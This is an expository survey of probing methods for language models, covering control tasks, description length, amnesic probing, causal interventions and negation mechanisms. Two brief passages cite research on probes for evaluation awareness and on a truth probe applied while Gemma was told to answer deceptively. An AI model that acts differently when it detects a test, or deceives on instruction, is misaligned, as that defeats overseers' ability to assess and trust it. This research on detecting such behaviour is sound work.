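An encoder with random parameters has learned nothing about language, but probes often do well on its representations. On the odd-word task, which requires spotting a replaced word, the probe scored 73.3% with an untrained BiLSTM-max encoder. It scored between 73.2% and 73.6% with six of the seven trained versions, and only 62.1% with the version trained on NLI.

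This does not happen with every design. The untrained Gated ConvNet scored 61.4%, and every kind of training improved its score. BiLSTM-last scored close to 50% before training and not much more after it.

The untrained encoders took pretrained word vectors as input, which helped them. A random network mixes each word's vector with those of its neighbours, and the probe could learn from 100,000 sentences which mixtures indicate a replaced word. But averaged word vectors scored only 54.2%, so the network's design must also contribute something, though Conneau and colleagues could not say what. In a preliminary comparison, the probe on the untrained encoder classified 83% of sentences as modified, when about 52% were. People judged only 38% to be modified.

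The 73.3% shows that the information is decodable, but not that the encoder learned anything. The relevant figure for learning is the improvement over an untrained copy, which can be small even for basic grammar. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) reports that Zhang and Bowman found almost no difference in part-of-speech accuracy between trained and untrained encoders in 2018. The trained encoders did better only when the probe had much less training data.

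Ray Choudhury and Kalra think that memorisation explains most such results. Even an untrained encoder gives a word a recognisable vector, so a probe can recall the label it saw for that word in training. They removed the test items that a probe could answer this way and compared BERT with an untrained copy. The last two columns give a linear probe's accuracy on the remaining items.

| Task | Items removed | BERT | Untrained BERT |
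|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (OntoNotes) | 98.1% | 81.6 | 17.4 |
| Type of name, such as person or place (OntoNotes) | 70.5% | 88.0 | 35.8 |
| Type of grammatical link between two words (Penn Treebank) | 62.2% | 78.6 | 33.6 |
| Whether two words have a grammatical link (Penn Treebank) | 68.0% | 64.5 | 63.1 |

The large gaps in the first three rows support the explanation. But the 2% of part-of-speech items that remain are unusual, because many are presumably words that never occur in the training data. The untrained copy's word vectors are also random, so its vector for a new word gives the probe very little information about the word's part of speech. Pretrained word vectors might do far better on these items even without context, so the gap doesn't show that BERT infers parts of speech from the sentence. In the last row, removing the repeated items left almost no gap.

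### Control tasks

To find out how much a probe can learn by itself, Hewitt and Liang gave it a second task with meaningless labels. In their control task for part of speech, every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it in every sentence. "Cabinet" might always count as an adverb and "the" as a verb. No linguistic property predicts these tags, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. Hewitt and Liang define

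selectivity = accuracy on the linguistic task − accuracy on the control task.

They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018 with two layers of context-dependent vectors. These are the results for the first layer, with 45 possible tags.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
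| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on real parts of speech, but it also learned arbitrary tags for most of the words, so its 97.3% is weak evidence that ELMo's vectors are organised by part of speech. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy and made memorising much harder. A selectivity of 26 shows only that this probe learns real tags much more easily than arbitrary ones, not that the representation is responsible for 26 of the 97 points.

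Selectivity can also change a comparison between representations. A linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors, but selectivity was 31.4 for the second layer and only 20.6 for the untrained network. Words are harder to identify from the second layer, so the probe must have relied more on other information to reach nearly the same accuracy. The probe on ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than the one on the second, but less selective.

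Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language, since a speaker has to memorise that "cabinet" is a noun. They add that control tasks remove ambiguity, because "love" can be a noun or a verb but has a single control tag.

Control tasks are supposed to measure the probe alone, but *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy fell substantially when the researchers replaced a trained model with a random one. Control accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe's capacity. This doesn't make selectivity useless, because Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers relies on that dependence.

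Barez and colleagues still recommend reporting a control-task baseline and using the simplest probe that works. But an ordinary control task can't show whether a probe relies on a cue like the majority tense. Its random labels are unrelated to both the cue and the property, so a probe that relied entirely on the cue could look highly selective.

### Description length

Hewitt and Liang had to choose the probe's size by hand. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed measuring how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the vectors for a set of words. Alice also has the labels and wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible.

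Without using the vectors, Alice needs log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits, for each of the part-of-speech tags. If she and Bob share a trained probe, she can use its predictions to shorten the message to

−Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ) bits,

where p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label yᵢ when it receives the vector xᵢ. A label with a probability of 0.5 costs one bit, and a label with a probability of 0.99 costs about 0.015 bits.

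Bob doesn't have the probe yet, so the message has to include its cost. Voita and Titov calculate this in two ways. In the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights along with the labels, and weights that needn't be precise cost less. In the online code, she sends the labels in blocks of increasing size. The first block goes without a probe. After each block, Alice and Bob train identical probes on all the labels sent so far and use them to encode the next block. The total length is

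t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1),

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability given by the probe after block i. The variational code is short when a simple probe is enough, and the online code is short when the probe needs few examples.

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo using a probe with two hidden layers. Each cell shows the figure for the real tags, then the figure for the random tags.

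| ELMo layer | Accuracy | Variational code (kilobits) | Online code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors without context | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| First layer | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

With the word vectors, the probe predicted the random tags more accurately than the real ones, but the random tags needed a much longer code. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on these vectors. Code length put the two sets of tags in the right order for all ten designs, but accuracy did so for only two. The main advantage of using code length is that the conclusion depends less on the researcher's choice of probe.

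The comparison with untrained encoders is less clear-cut. For part of speech, the first layer needed 209 kilobits with training and 273 without. For coreference (deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing), the variational code for the second layer was slightly longer with training (56.8 kilobits) than without it (54.3), but the online code was shorter with training (55 kilobits against 65).

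Ray Choudhury and Kalra argue that such codes may be unnecessary for large datasets, because a plain linear probe already separates trained from untrained encoders once repeated items are removed. But their method discards nearly all the items in some datasets, while description length can be measured on all of them. Neither method solves the majority-tense problem, because always reporting the most common tense is an easy rule to learn and would also give a short code.

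### Can a representation contain more than the sentence?

Pimentel and colleagues doubt that the amount of information in a representation is worth measuring. Let S be a sentence, R the vectors an encoder computes from it, and T a property of S, such as the part of speech of one of its words. The mutual information I(T; R) is how much knowing R reduces uncertainty about T. Their argument has four steps.

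1. The encoder computes R from S alone. Processing S can lose information about T but can't add any, so I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S). This is the data-processing inequality.
2. Assume that no two sentences get exactly the same vectors. Then R determines S, and in principle one could compute S from R.
3. The same inequality now applies in the other direction, so I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R).
4. Therefore I(T; R) = I(T; S).

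The assumption in step 2 is mild if the vectors consist of real numbers, because two vectors are then extremely unlikely to be identical. Pimentel and colleagues ignore the limited precision of computers.

So BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and researchers know this before they train a probe. The argument doesn't depend on training, so it also applies to an untrained encoder that gives every sentence different vectors. Pimentel and colleagues infer that there is no difference between a probe learning the task and a representation encoding the property. They recommend using the most accurate probe available, however complex, because it gives the closest estimate of I(T; R).

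The argument is valid, but it doesn't address how easy the information is to extract, which is what most researchers want to know. An encrypted sentence contains the same information about its tense as the original, but nobody can read off the tense without the key. Ease of extraction matters because a model's later layers can do only limited computation, so they can make little use of information that takes a huge computation to recover.

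Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this reply and call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction. They point out that the number of layers in a probe doesn't adequately measure ease, because a network with one hidden layer can represent extremely complicated functions if the layer is wide enough. Description length is a better candidate, but it measures how easily a particular family of probes can extract the property, which may differ from how easily the rest of the model can.

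Their experiments show how much ease of extraction matters. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText word vectors, which ignore context, in eleven languages. In theory, BERT's vectors can't contain less information about part of speech than the word alone. But in six of the languages, the estimate of that information was lower for BERT than for fastText, even though the researchers trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best. With limited training data, the probes couldn't extract all the information in BERT's vectors.

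In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech is 3.61 bits. FastText word vectors left 0.39 bits of this and BERT left 0.23. The word alone therefore nearly determines its part of speech, which makes part of speech a poor test of whether a model uses context. Grammatical relations, such as subject and object, are a better test, and BERT did better on them in all eleven languages. In English it left 0.45 of 4.48 bits, compared with 1.00 for fastText. Pimentel and colleagues present this difference as only 12% more information, but it is also more than half of the uncertainty that fastText left.

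A useful claim that a representation encodes a property means that the property is easier to extract from that representation than from a stated baseline, such as word vectors or an untrained encoder. A failed probe can't show that the information is absent, and Barez and colleagues list inferring absence from a failed probe among the misuses of probing.

### Format cues in large language models

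Probes on recent models often look for more abstract properties than part of speech, and researchers often take the examples for each label from a different dataset. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, did this deliberately with Qwen3-14B, taking deductive problems from one dataset, inductive problems from another, and problems about finding the best explanation from a third. A linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. When they removed from the vectors everything that a linear model could predict from the source dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response, accuracy fell to 33.5%, about the same as guessing.

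Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the probe had detected only the format of the task. The fall in accuracy can't establish this. Each type of reasoning came from exactly one dataset, so removing every linear trace of the dataset also removes every linear trace of the label, whatever the model represents. But the experiment shows that the original 100% accuracy was no evidence of distinct representations for the three types of reasoning, since a probe that distinguished only the datasets would have scored the same.

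A better design varies the format and the property independently. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) applies this design to probes meant to detect whether a model distinguishes tests from real use. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B learned to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. When user requests were rewritten in a benchmark format, such as multiple choice, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting them in an academic tone had almost no effect. The probe classified none of the test items that looked like conversation as tests.

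Devbunova then trained a probe on all four combinations of format and context. Errors on the reformatted requests fell to 7.2%, and the probe recognised all the conversational test items. This rules out benchmark format as the explanation, but the conversational items all came from one dataset, MuTual. The probe had trained on other items from MuTual, so it may have learned to recognise the dataset.

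Researchers can also adapt control tasks to a specific cue they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that separate successful from failed states, each a vector from some point in a model's written reasoning. The success rate varies with position, so a probe could score well just by detecting where in the reasoning a vector came from. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels among vectors from the same position, which kept each position's success rate but removed any other link between vectors and labels.

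All 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. The average advantage was 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Position alone therefore can't explain the probes' success, but a cue that varies among vectors from the same position still could.

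## Does the model use what a probe finds?

A property can be easy to read from a model's representations even if the model did not need it in training. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by making a simple change to the training data.

### Training data with only one tense

They used an automatic parser to pick out the MNLI pairs whose main verbs are both in the past tense, and trained NLI models on only those 69,652 pairs. Because tense never varied, it could not help a model choose between entailment, contradiction and neutral. They then froze the models and trained a probe to tell past from present tense in other sentences. For comparison, they trained models with the same designs on the same number of ordinary MNLI pairs, where tense varies. They repeated the experiment with pairs that have only singular subjects, and again with pairs that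 have only singular direct objects.

Each cell below gives two probe accuracies, the first for a model trained on ordinary data and the second for one trained on data where the property never varied. Guessing gives 50%. CBOW adds up the vectors of the words in a sentence, and "BiLSTM, average" averages the vectors that a BiLSTM computes at each word.

| Encoder | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
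|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 82.4 / 82.2 | 76.6 / 75.7 | 75.5 / 74.4 |
| BiLSTM, average | 82.9 / 82.8 | 79.5 / 78.8 | 76.1 / 75.5 |
| BiLSTM-max | 81.1 / 81.0 | 78.6 / 79.5 | 74.8 / 72.4 |
| BiLSTM-last | 80.4 / 78.4 | 81.5 / 78.9 | 72.7 / 72.8 |

The largest gap is 2.6 points. So a probe's 82% accuracy at reading tense from an NLI model is no evidence that the model uses tense for NLI. The experiment doesn't show that NLI models ignore tense, either. A model trained on ordinary MNLI may well use tense for some pairs, but we can't tell from the probe's score.

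The parser-based tense labels matched the original probing labels on only 89% of sentences, so some present-tense sentences probably remained in the one-tense data. These leftover sentences are unlikely to explain why the scores barely changed.

Much of what the probe found, especially about tense, came from the word vectors. The models started with GloVe vectors, which were learned from a large body of text before the NLI training began. When Ravichander and colleagues trained CBOW on all of MNLI with random starting vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell from 83.7% to 60.1% on tense and from 76.9% to 67.0% on subject number. When a model starts with pretrained vectors, the probe's score alone therefore doesn't show how much the earlier training and the NLI training each contributed.

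The probe beat guessing even with random vectors, and again its accuracy was about the same whether or not tense had varied in training (61.3% and 61.4% for CBOW). As with untrained encoders, the probe may have learned from its own training sentences that a word like "was" tends to occur with a past-tense main verb.

The researchers also built an artificial task to see whether a network stores noise. In this task, one string of letters "entails" another if both begin with the same letter, *a* or *b*. They inserted a *c* into half of the strings at random, so it was unrelated to the answer. After training, a probe could detect the *c* from a BiLSTM's vectors considerably more often than chance. When they made the vectors smaller, the network did the task just as well, but the probe became less accurate. A network with spare capacity apparently keeps details of its input that it doesn't need.

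These encoders all predate transformers, which Ravichander and colleagues left to future work. Other researchers intervened on BERT's representations and reached a similar conclusion about that model.

### Removing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, developed a way to remove a property from a model's representations and measure how much worse the model then performs. They applied it to BERT's main task, predicting words.

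1. Train a linear probe to predict the property, such as part of speech, from BERT's final vectors.
2. Remove from every vector the directions that the probe relies on. For a probe with a single weight vector w, the new vector is h′ = h − [(w·h)/(w·w)] w. Then w·h′ = 0 for every word, so the probe can no longer tell the words apart.
3. Train a new probe on the altered vectors. It usually finds other directions that carry the same property, so remove those too. Repeat until a new probe does no better than always giving the most common label.
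4. Pass the altered vectors to BERT's unchanged output layer and count how many words it still predicts correctly.

Any damage to the vectors could lower the score, so Elazar and colleagues also removed an equal number of random directions. If that lowers the score just as much, the experiment gives no evidence that BERT uses the property.

In the main experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to output, so it initially got 94% of words right. The last two columns show the percentage it still got right.

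| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Type of grammatical link | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
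| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe found the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the most common label. Yet removing this information did not hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties, the probe's accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much removal hurt performance, although six is a very small sample.

Elazar and colleagues suggest, however, that BERT may use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer and no longer need them in the last one. When they repeated the experiment with the target word hidden, as in BERT's pretraining, removing the boundaries lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9% for phrase starts and 56.2% for phrase ends. A claim that a model does or doesn't use a property therefore has to specify the layer and the task.

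Part-of-speech information mattered mostly for predicting grammatical words. With the target word hidden, removing this information cut BERT's accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4% and on determiners, such as "the", from 82% to 17%. On nouns, accuracy fell only from 43% to 34%. In the sentences the researchers inspected, BERT then predicted "rotate" in place of "and" and "say" in place of "of". Such errors would be expected if the model lacked information about which part of speech belonged in the gap.

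### Why a fall in accuracy can mislead

The BERT vectors in these experiments have 768 dimensions. Removing 738 directions to erase grammatical links leaves only 30, which can hold little information of any kind. The fall to 7.1% is therefore hard to interpret, especially as removing random directions left only 12.3%.

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) reran three of the six tests and added two methods that remove fewer directions. Mean projection takes the average vector for each label, subtracts the average vector for all the other labels, and removes the resulting direction. This means removing one direction per label, or 12 for the coarse parts of speech. LEACE removes equally few and mathematically guarantees that no linear probe can recover the property.

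The cells give BERT's word accuracy after removing the property, then after removing as many random directions.

| Property | Original method, rerun | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
| Type of grammatical link | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |

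With the original method, random removal did more harm than targeted removal in two of the three tests, so those two give no evidence that the model uses the property. With the gentler methods, random removal does almost nothing, so those tests do give evidence of use. The results also suggest that the original experiment overestimated the effect. Removing the coarse parts of speech lowered performance by 32 points in 2020, but by only 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE.

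A probe for a property may also rely on features that belong to the task when the property and the task are correlated, as negation and contradiction are in NLI datasets. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, and showed that it can happen even if the property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Their proof concerns probes that maximise the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest examples. If task features happen to separate those examples correctly, giving those features some weight widens the margin.

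Here is a made-up case with two numbers. Suppose an NLI model represents a sentence pair as (1, 2). The first number is positive for contradictions, and the second is positive if the hypothesis contains a negation word. The model answers from the first number and ignores the second. A perfect probe for negation would use the direction (0, 1), and removing it would give (1, 0), which leaves the answer unchanged. Suppose instead that the probe has learned the tilted direction (0.6, 0.8). Its score for the pair is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, and removing that direction gives

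(1, 2) − 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.32, 0.24).

The first number is now negative, so the model no longer answers "contradiction". A researcher would conclude that the model had relied on negation words, although it never used them.

Kumar and colleagues found this kind of damage on MNLI and three other datasets. The original removal method destroyed more task information as the correlation between property and task grew stronger, until the model's accuracy fell to chance. Amnesic probing is therefore least trustworthy when that correlation is strong, as it is when testing whether an NLI model uses "not" as a cue.

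### Changing a property's value

Researchers can also change a property's value, for example from singular to plural, instead of removing the property. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) compared both approaches on subject-verb agreement in BERT. In "The boy with the keys ___ the door", for example, BERT should prefer "locks" to "lock". BERT chose the correct verb form in 98.6% of the test sentences.

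A method called AlterRep moves BERT's vector for the blank across a probe's boundary, from the singular side to the plural side. If BERT relies on the number of the subject, it should now prefer "lock". To check the edit itself, Canby and colleagues trained separate probes on other sentences and used them for two measurements. Completeness is how fully the edited vector now reads as plural. Selectivity here means how little the edit changes another property, the number of the distracting noun "keys" (Hewitt and Liang use the word for something else). The overall reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness C and selectivity S:

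R = 2CS / (C + S).

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep (changes the number) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM (changes the number) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP (removes the number) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE (removes the number) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

INLP, the removal method from amnesic probing, uses the same trained classifiers as AlterRep, so the difference between them comes from how they change the vector. Canby and colleagues suggest that removal aims to produce something that doesn't exist. Changing "boy" to plural gives "boys", but English has no noun without a number, so no vector for one came up when BERT or the checking probes were trained. If so, INLP's score may be low partly because the checking probes weren't trained on such vectors.

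With AlterRep, BERT's accuracy fell to almost zero at most settings, so it nearly always chose the wrong verb form. This is much stronger evidence of use than a probe's accuracy, but it isn't conclusive. The selectivity of 0.72 means that the edit also disturbed information about the other noun, and a model that followed the nearest noun would respond to that. These figures are for BERT's final layer, so they don't show how BERT identified the subject. Canby and colleagues don't claim that the experiment settles whether BERT uses the subject's number.

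Using a probe to choose the direction of the edit is another possible weakness, because the probe's boundary may not match the one the model uses. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, choose the edit without a probe. After "The key", they compute the change to the vector that most raises the model's score for "are" relative to its score for "is". They then use separate probes to check whether the edited vector is classified as plural and whether other properties have stayed the same. By these measures, their method was more reliable than earlier ones on Llama 3 8B and the much smaller Pythia-70M.

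However, the change of verb is not evidence in itself, because the method chooses the edit to produce that change. At the last layer, the edit adds the difference between the model's output weights for "are" and "is". The informative result is that this edit also changes a probe's prediction about the subject.

### Copying a vector from another sentence

Activation patching does not require training a probe. Researchers run a model on "The key to the cabinet" and save its internal vectors. They then run it on "The keys to the cabinet", but replace one vector with the corresponding saved one. If the model now gives "is" a higher probability than "are", the saved vector carried information the model uses to choose the verb. Researchers can repeat this for each layer and position to find where in the network that information affects the verb.

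Patching can also mislead, because researchers often replace only part of a vector, and the resulting combination may be one that no real sentence produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that edited vectors often fall outside the model's natural range, across a wide variety of methods. This can be harmless if the network processes the edited vector as it would a normal one. But the vector may also activate a normally inactive part of the network and change the answer through a route the model doesn't ordinarily use.

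*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports that Makelov and colleagues showed that patching part of a vector can succeed through such a dormant pathway, and that Wu and colleagues disputed how common this is in practice. The paper builds test cases with known correct verdicts so that researchers can measure how well they detect harmful edits.

### Readable features that do little

Sparse autoencoders can help test which parts of a probe's direction the model uses. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite a model's vector as a sum of a few "features", chosen from thousands of learned directions. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used one with 16,384 features to study a truth probe on Gemma 2 9B. They instructed the model to answer deceptively, then had it judge factual statements as true or false.

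They ranked the features twice, by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction and by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to that feature. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common. Chance would give fewer than one, so the probe had found something relevant to the model, but the model's choice was most sensitive to a largely different set of features.

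They then deleted 16 features at a time. Deleting shared features changed 13% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random features. Deleting 54 shared features changed 27% of the answers. Deleting the probe-only features affected the probe's output more than the model's answers.

The contrast arises partly because Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared features for their influence on the answer. When they ranked features on half of the data and deleted them on the other half, the gap was smaller, 12.2% against 8.5%. The result supports the limited conclusion that a probe's weights alone don't identify the features a model uses, even if the probe's direction as a whole has some effect on the model's answers.

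A probe may also be able to read information long before a model's answers reflect it. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, followed six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, through eight stages of training. On four families of tasks, a linear probe could read the right answer almost perfectly after 1,000 of 143,000 training steps. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the 12-billion-parameter model's own output started at 0.52 and passed 0.9 only at the last stage, when it reached 0.91.

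Xun then pushed the models' vectors along the probe's direction. In 43 of 48 combinations of model and stage, this had no more effect than a push in a random direction. Four of the other five pushes made the right answer less likely, and one made it more likely. With 48 tests, two or three would look significant by chance.

This is good evidence that a direction useful for reading a property may be useless for changing behaviour. It isn't evidence that the models didn't use the information, because each push changed only one place in the network, along one direction. A model may use the same information in another form, as the truth probe's features suggest.

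### The overlap heuristics inside BERT

These questions also apply to heuristics. In *Supervised and Unsupervised Probing of Shortcut Learning*, Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux (2025) studied when and where BERT acquires the word-overlap heuristics that fail on HANS. They fine-tuned BERT-large on different amounts of MNLI data, keeping only entailments and contradictions. They then trained probes on layer 23 of 24, with MNLI and HANS items, to judge whether the hypothesis follows from the premise.

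| Training pairs | Probe accuracy on MNLI | Probe accuracy on HANS |
|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained only) | 59 | 61 |
| 1,000 from MNLI | 71 | 70 |
| 8,000 from MNLI | 73 | 58 |
| 16,000 from MNLI | 86 | 72 |
| 8,000 from MNLI and 8,000 from HANS | 83 | 83 |

Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux use the gap between the columns to measure reliance on the overlap heuristics. By this measure, the heuristics are absent after pretraining and appear with more than 1,000 fine-tuning examples. In the models trained on 8,000 and 16,000 MNLI pairs, the gap is largest in the last five layers. These results fit the view that BERT learns the heuristics from MNLI rather than from ordinary text.

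The measure is indirect, though. HANS sentences differ from MNLI sentences in many ways, so training on MNLI could make MNLI items easier to read even without a heuristic. The researchers also can't fully explain the sharp drop on HANS at 8,000 pairs, and they didn't intervene on the late layers to test whether those layers cause the wrong answers.

After training on 16,000 MNLI pairs, BERT's own answers on HANS were still near chance, while the probe reached 72%. The researchers conclude that the model retained relevant information that it did not use. But as with Delbari and Pilehvar's classifier, a probe trained on labelled HANS items may partly have learned to recognise the templates. A second probe, trained without labels to find a direction that separates a statement from its opposite, stayed close to 50% on HANS. So either the information was hard to find without labels, or the first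 probe's score came partly from what it learned from the labelled items.

### Sensitive to "not" and still wrong

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that a model can process a property correctly and still give the wrong answer. The researchers wrote 162 questions in four formats each, with a positive version of every prompt. For example, "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" is paired with "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a". They chose one right answer for each prompt, here "dog" for the negative and "frog" for the positive, and counted a model as correct if it gave the right answer a higher probability than the other.

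They also measured sensitivity, the share of pairs in which replacing "indeed" with "not" moves the model's preference in the right direction:

log [p(dog)/p(frog)] with "not" > log [p(dog)/p(frog)] with "indeed".

Finally, they disabled attention in the later layers. A transformer uses attention to move information from one word's position to another. From a chosen layer onwards, they let the last position take in information only from itself and the first position, which holds a marker with no content.

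| Model | Correct with "indeed" | Correct with "not" | Sensitivity | Correct with "not", late attention disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen 3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |

Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing, but its preference moved the right way in 97.4% of pairs. Accuracy alone would therefore suggest that the model can't handle negation, even though it responds to it. For example, if "frog" is a hundred times as likely as "dog" after "indeed" but only three times as likely after "not", the model has responded to the negation but still gets the answer wrong.

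Sensitivity is weak evidence, because a model would show it even if "not" only weakened its association between amphibians and frogs, without making it prefer other animals. The accuracies are better evidence. A model that treated "not" and "indeed" alike would have the same preference in both prompts, so it would be right on exactly one prompt in each pair and its two accuracies would add up to 100%. Llama's add up to 145.7%, so it must have reversed its preference and been right on both prompts in at least 45.7% of pairs.

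Zhou and colleagues attribute many of the errors to attention in the middle-to-late layers, which promotes words associated with "amphibian" even when "not" comes before it. Disabling this attention raised accuracy in all six models and barely affected the positive prompts, so it did not just make the models less confident in general. The figure of 67.8% is somewhat inflated because the researchers tried every starting layer and reported the best result, which for Llama came from layer 17 of 32.

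The shortcut seems to form early in training. In saved versions of OLMo 2, accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply at first, then rose and levelled off at about 50%. The early drop suggests a systematic bias toward the positive answer, since random answers would have kept accuracy near 50%.

### How the models process "not"

Zhou and colleagues compared two accounts of how the part of the model that handles negation correctly might work. It might first promote animals in general and then suppress the amphibians, or it might construct a representation of "not an amphibian" and use it to promote suitable animals directly. They studied Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B in detail and found evidence of both, with construction playing the larger role.

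In Llama, information about "not" reaches the position of the negated word within the first few layers. By layer 4, a probe there could tell negated from positive prompts almost perfectly. One experiment disabled attention in a few layers at a time to find out which later layers use this information. Accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply when the disabled layers were around layer 14 and rose when they were around layer 17. A second experiment copied attention outputs from the positive prompt into the negated one, and the middle layers again had the most influence on the answer.

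They then translated the attention outputs in layers 10 to 18 into the words these outputs promote most. These words included "solid" for "not gas" and "America" for "not in Asia". Another language model judged the word lists and found a word related to the negated phrase in more than 80% of prompts, and suppressed words related to the original concept in more than 30%.

The layer-by-layer interventions are the strongest evidence for this account. The word lists are weaker evidence because ten words from each of nine layers give the judge ninety chances per prompt to find a match. The evidence for the last step, in which later layers turn the constructed representation into an answer, comes from a few cases. The researchers inspected about 20 prompts by hand and found interpretable features for eight.

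The choice of answer words affects the accuracy figures but not the pattern. When Zhou and colleagues averaged over several right and several wrong answers per prompt, Llama's accuracy with "not" rose from 50.5% to 54.6%, and its sensitivity rose to 98.8%. All six models are base models, not trained to follow instructions, with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. The prompts contain only explicit negation, so the results may not extend to words like "nobody" or "unhappy".

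### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's competence (knowledge of the language) from performance (the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion). Few people can follow "The mouse the cat the dog chased caught died" when they hear it. With pencil and paper, they can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat caught the mouse and the mouse died. They failed at first because of limited memory, so the failure doesn't show that they lack knowledge of how English relative clauses work.

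The distinction between competence and performance also applies to Llama 3.1 8B's answers. The model has a mechanism that processes negation, but another mechanism often overrides the result, so the model does badly on negated prompts despite having at least some competence in negation. A benchmark measures performance, so it can underestimate competence in cases like this. It can also overestimate competence, because a model can do well on SICK's contradictions without any competence in negation by answering "contradiction" whenever "not" appears.

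The comparison with people has limits. Memory affects speech, arithmetic and much else, so there are independent reasons to separate it from knowledge of grammar. Llama's late attention, by contrast, came out of the same training as its negation mechanism. The researchers decided to call one of them knowledge and the other interference, and they already knew which answers were right.

The distinction between competence and performance could also excuse any failure, if every wrong answer counted as a lapse in performance. To prevent this, an intervention meant to reveal a competence must not supply it. A new classifier trained on thousands of labelled examples may learn the ability itself, which is why the probe results on HANS are hard to interpret. Disabling attention is a better test, because it adds no information about negation. The researchers used the right answers only to choose one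 of 32 layers, which is too little information to teach a model what "not" means.

Even then, Llama got almost a third of the negated prompts wrong. Its competence may be partial, or other shortcuts may remain. The difference matters for improving the model, because a mechanism that already works may only need less interference, while a missing one has to be learned. Only the model's performance matters to someone who just wants an answer.

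## Do today's large language models still succeed through shortcuts?

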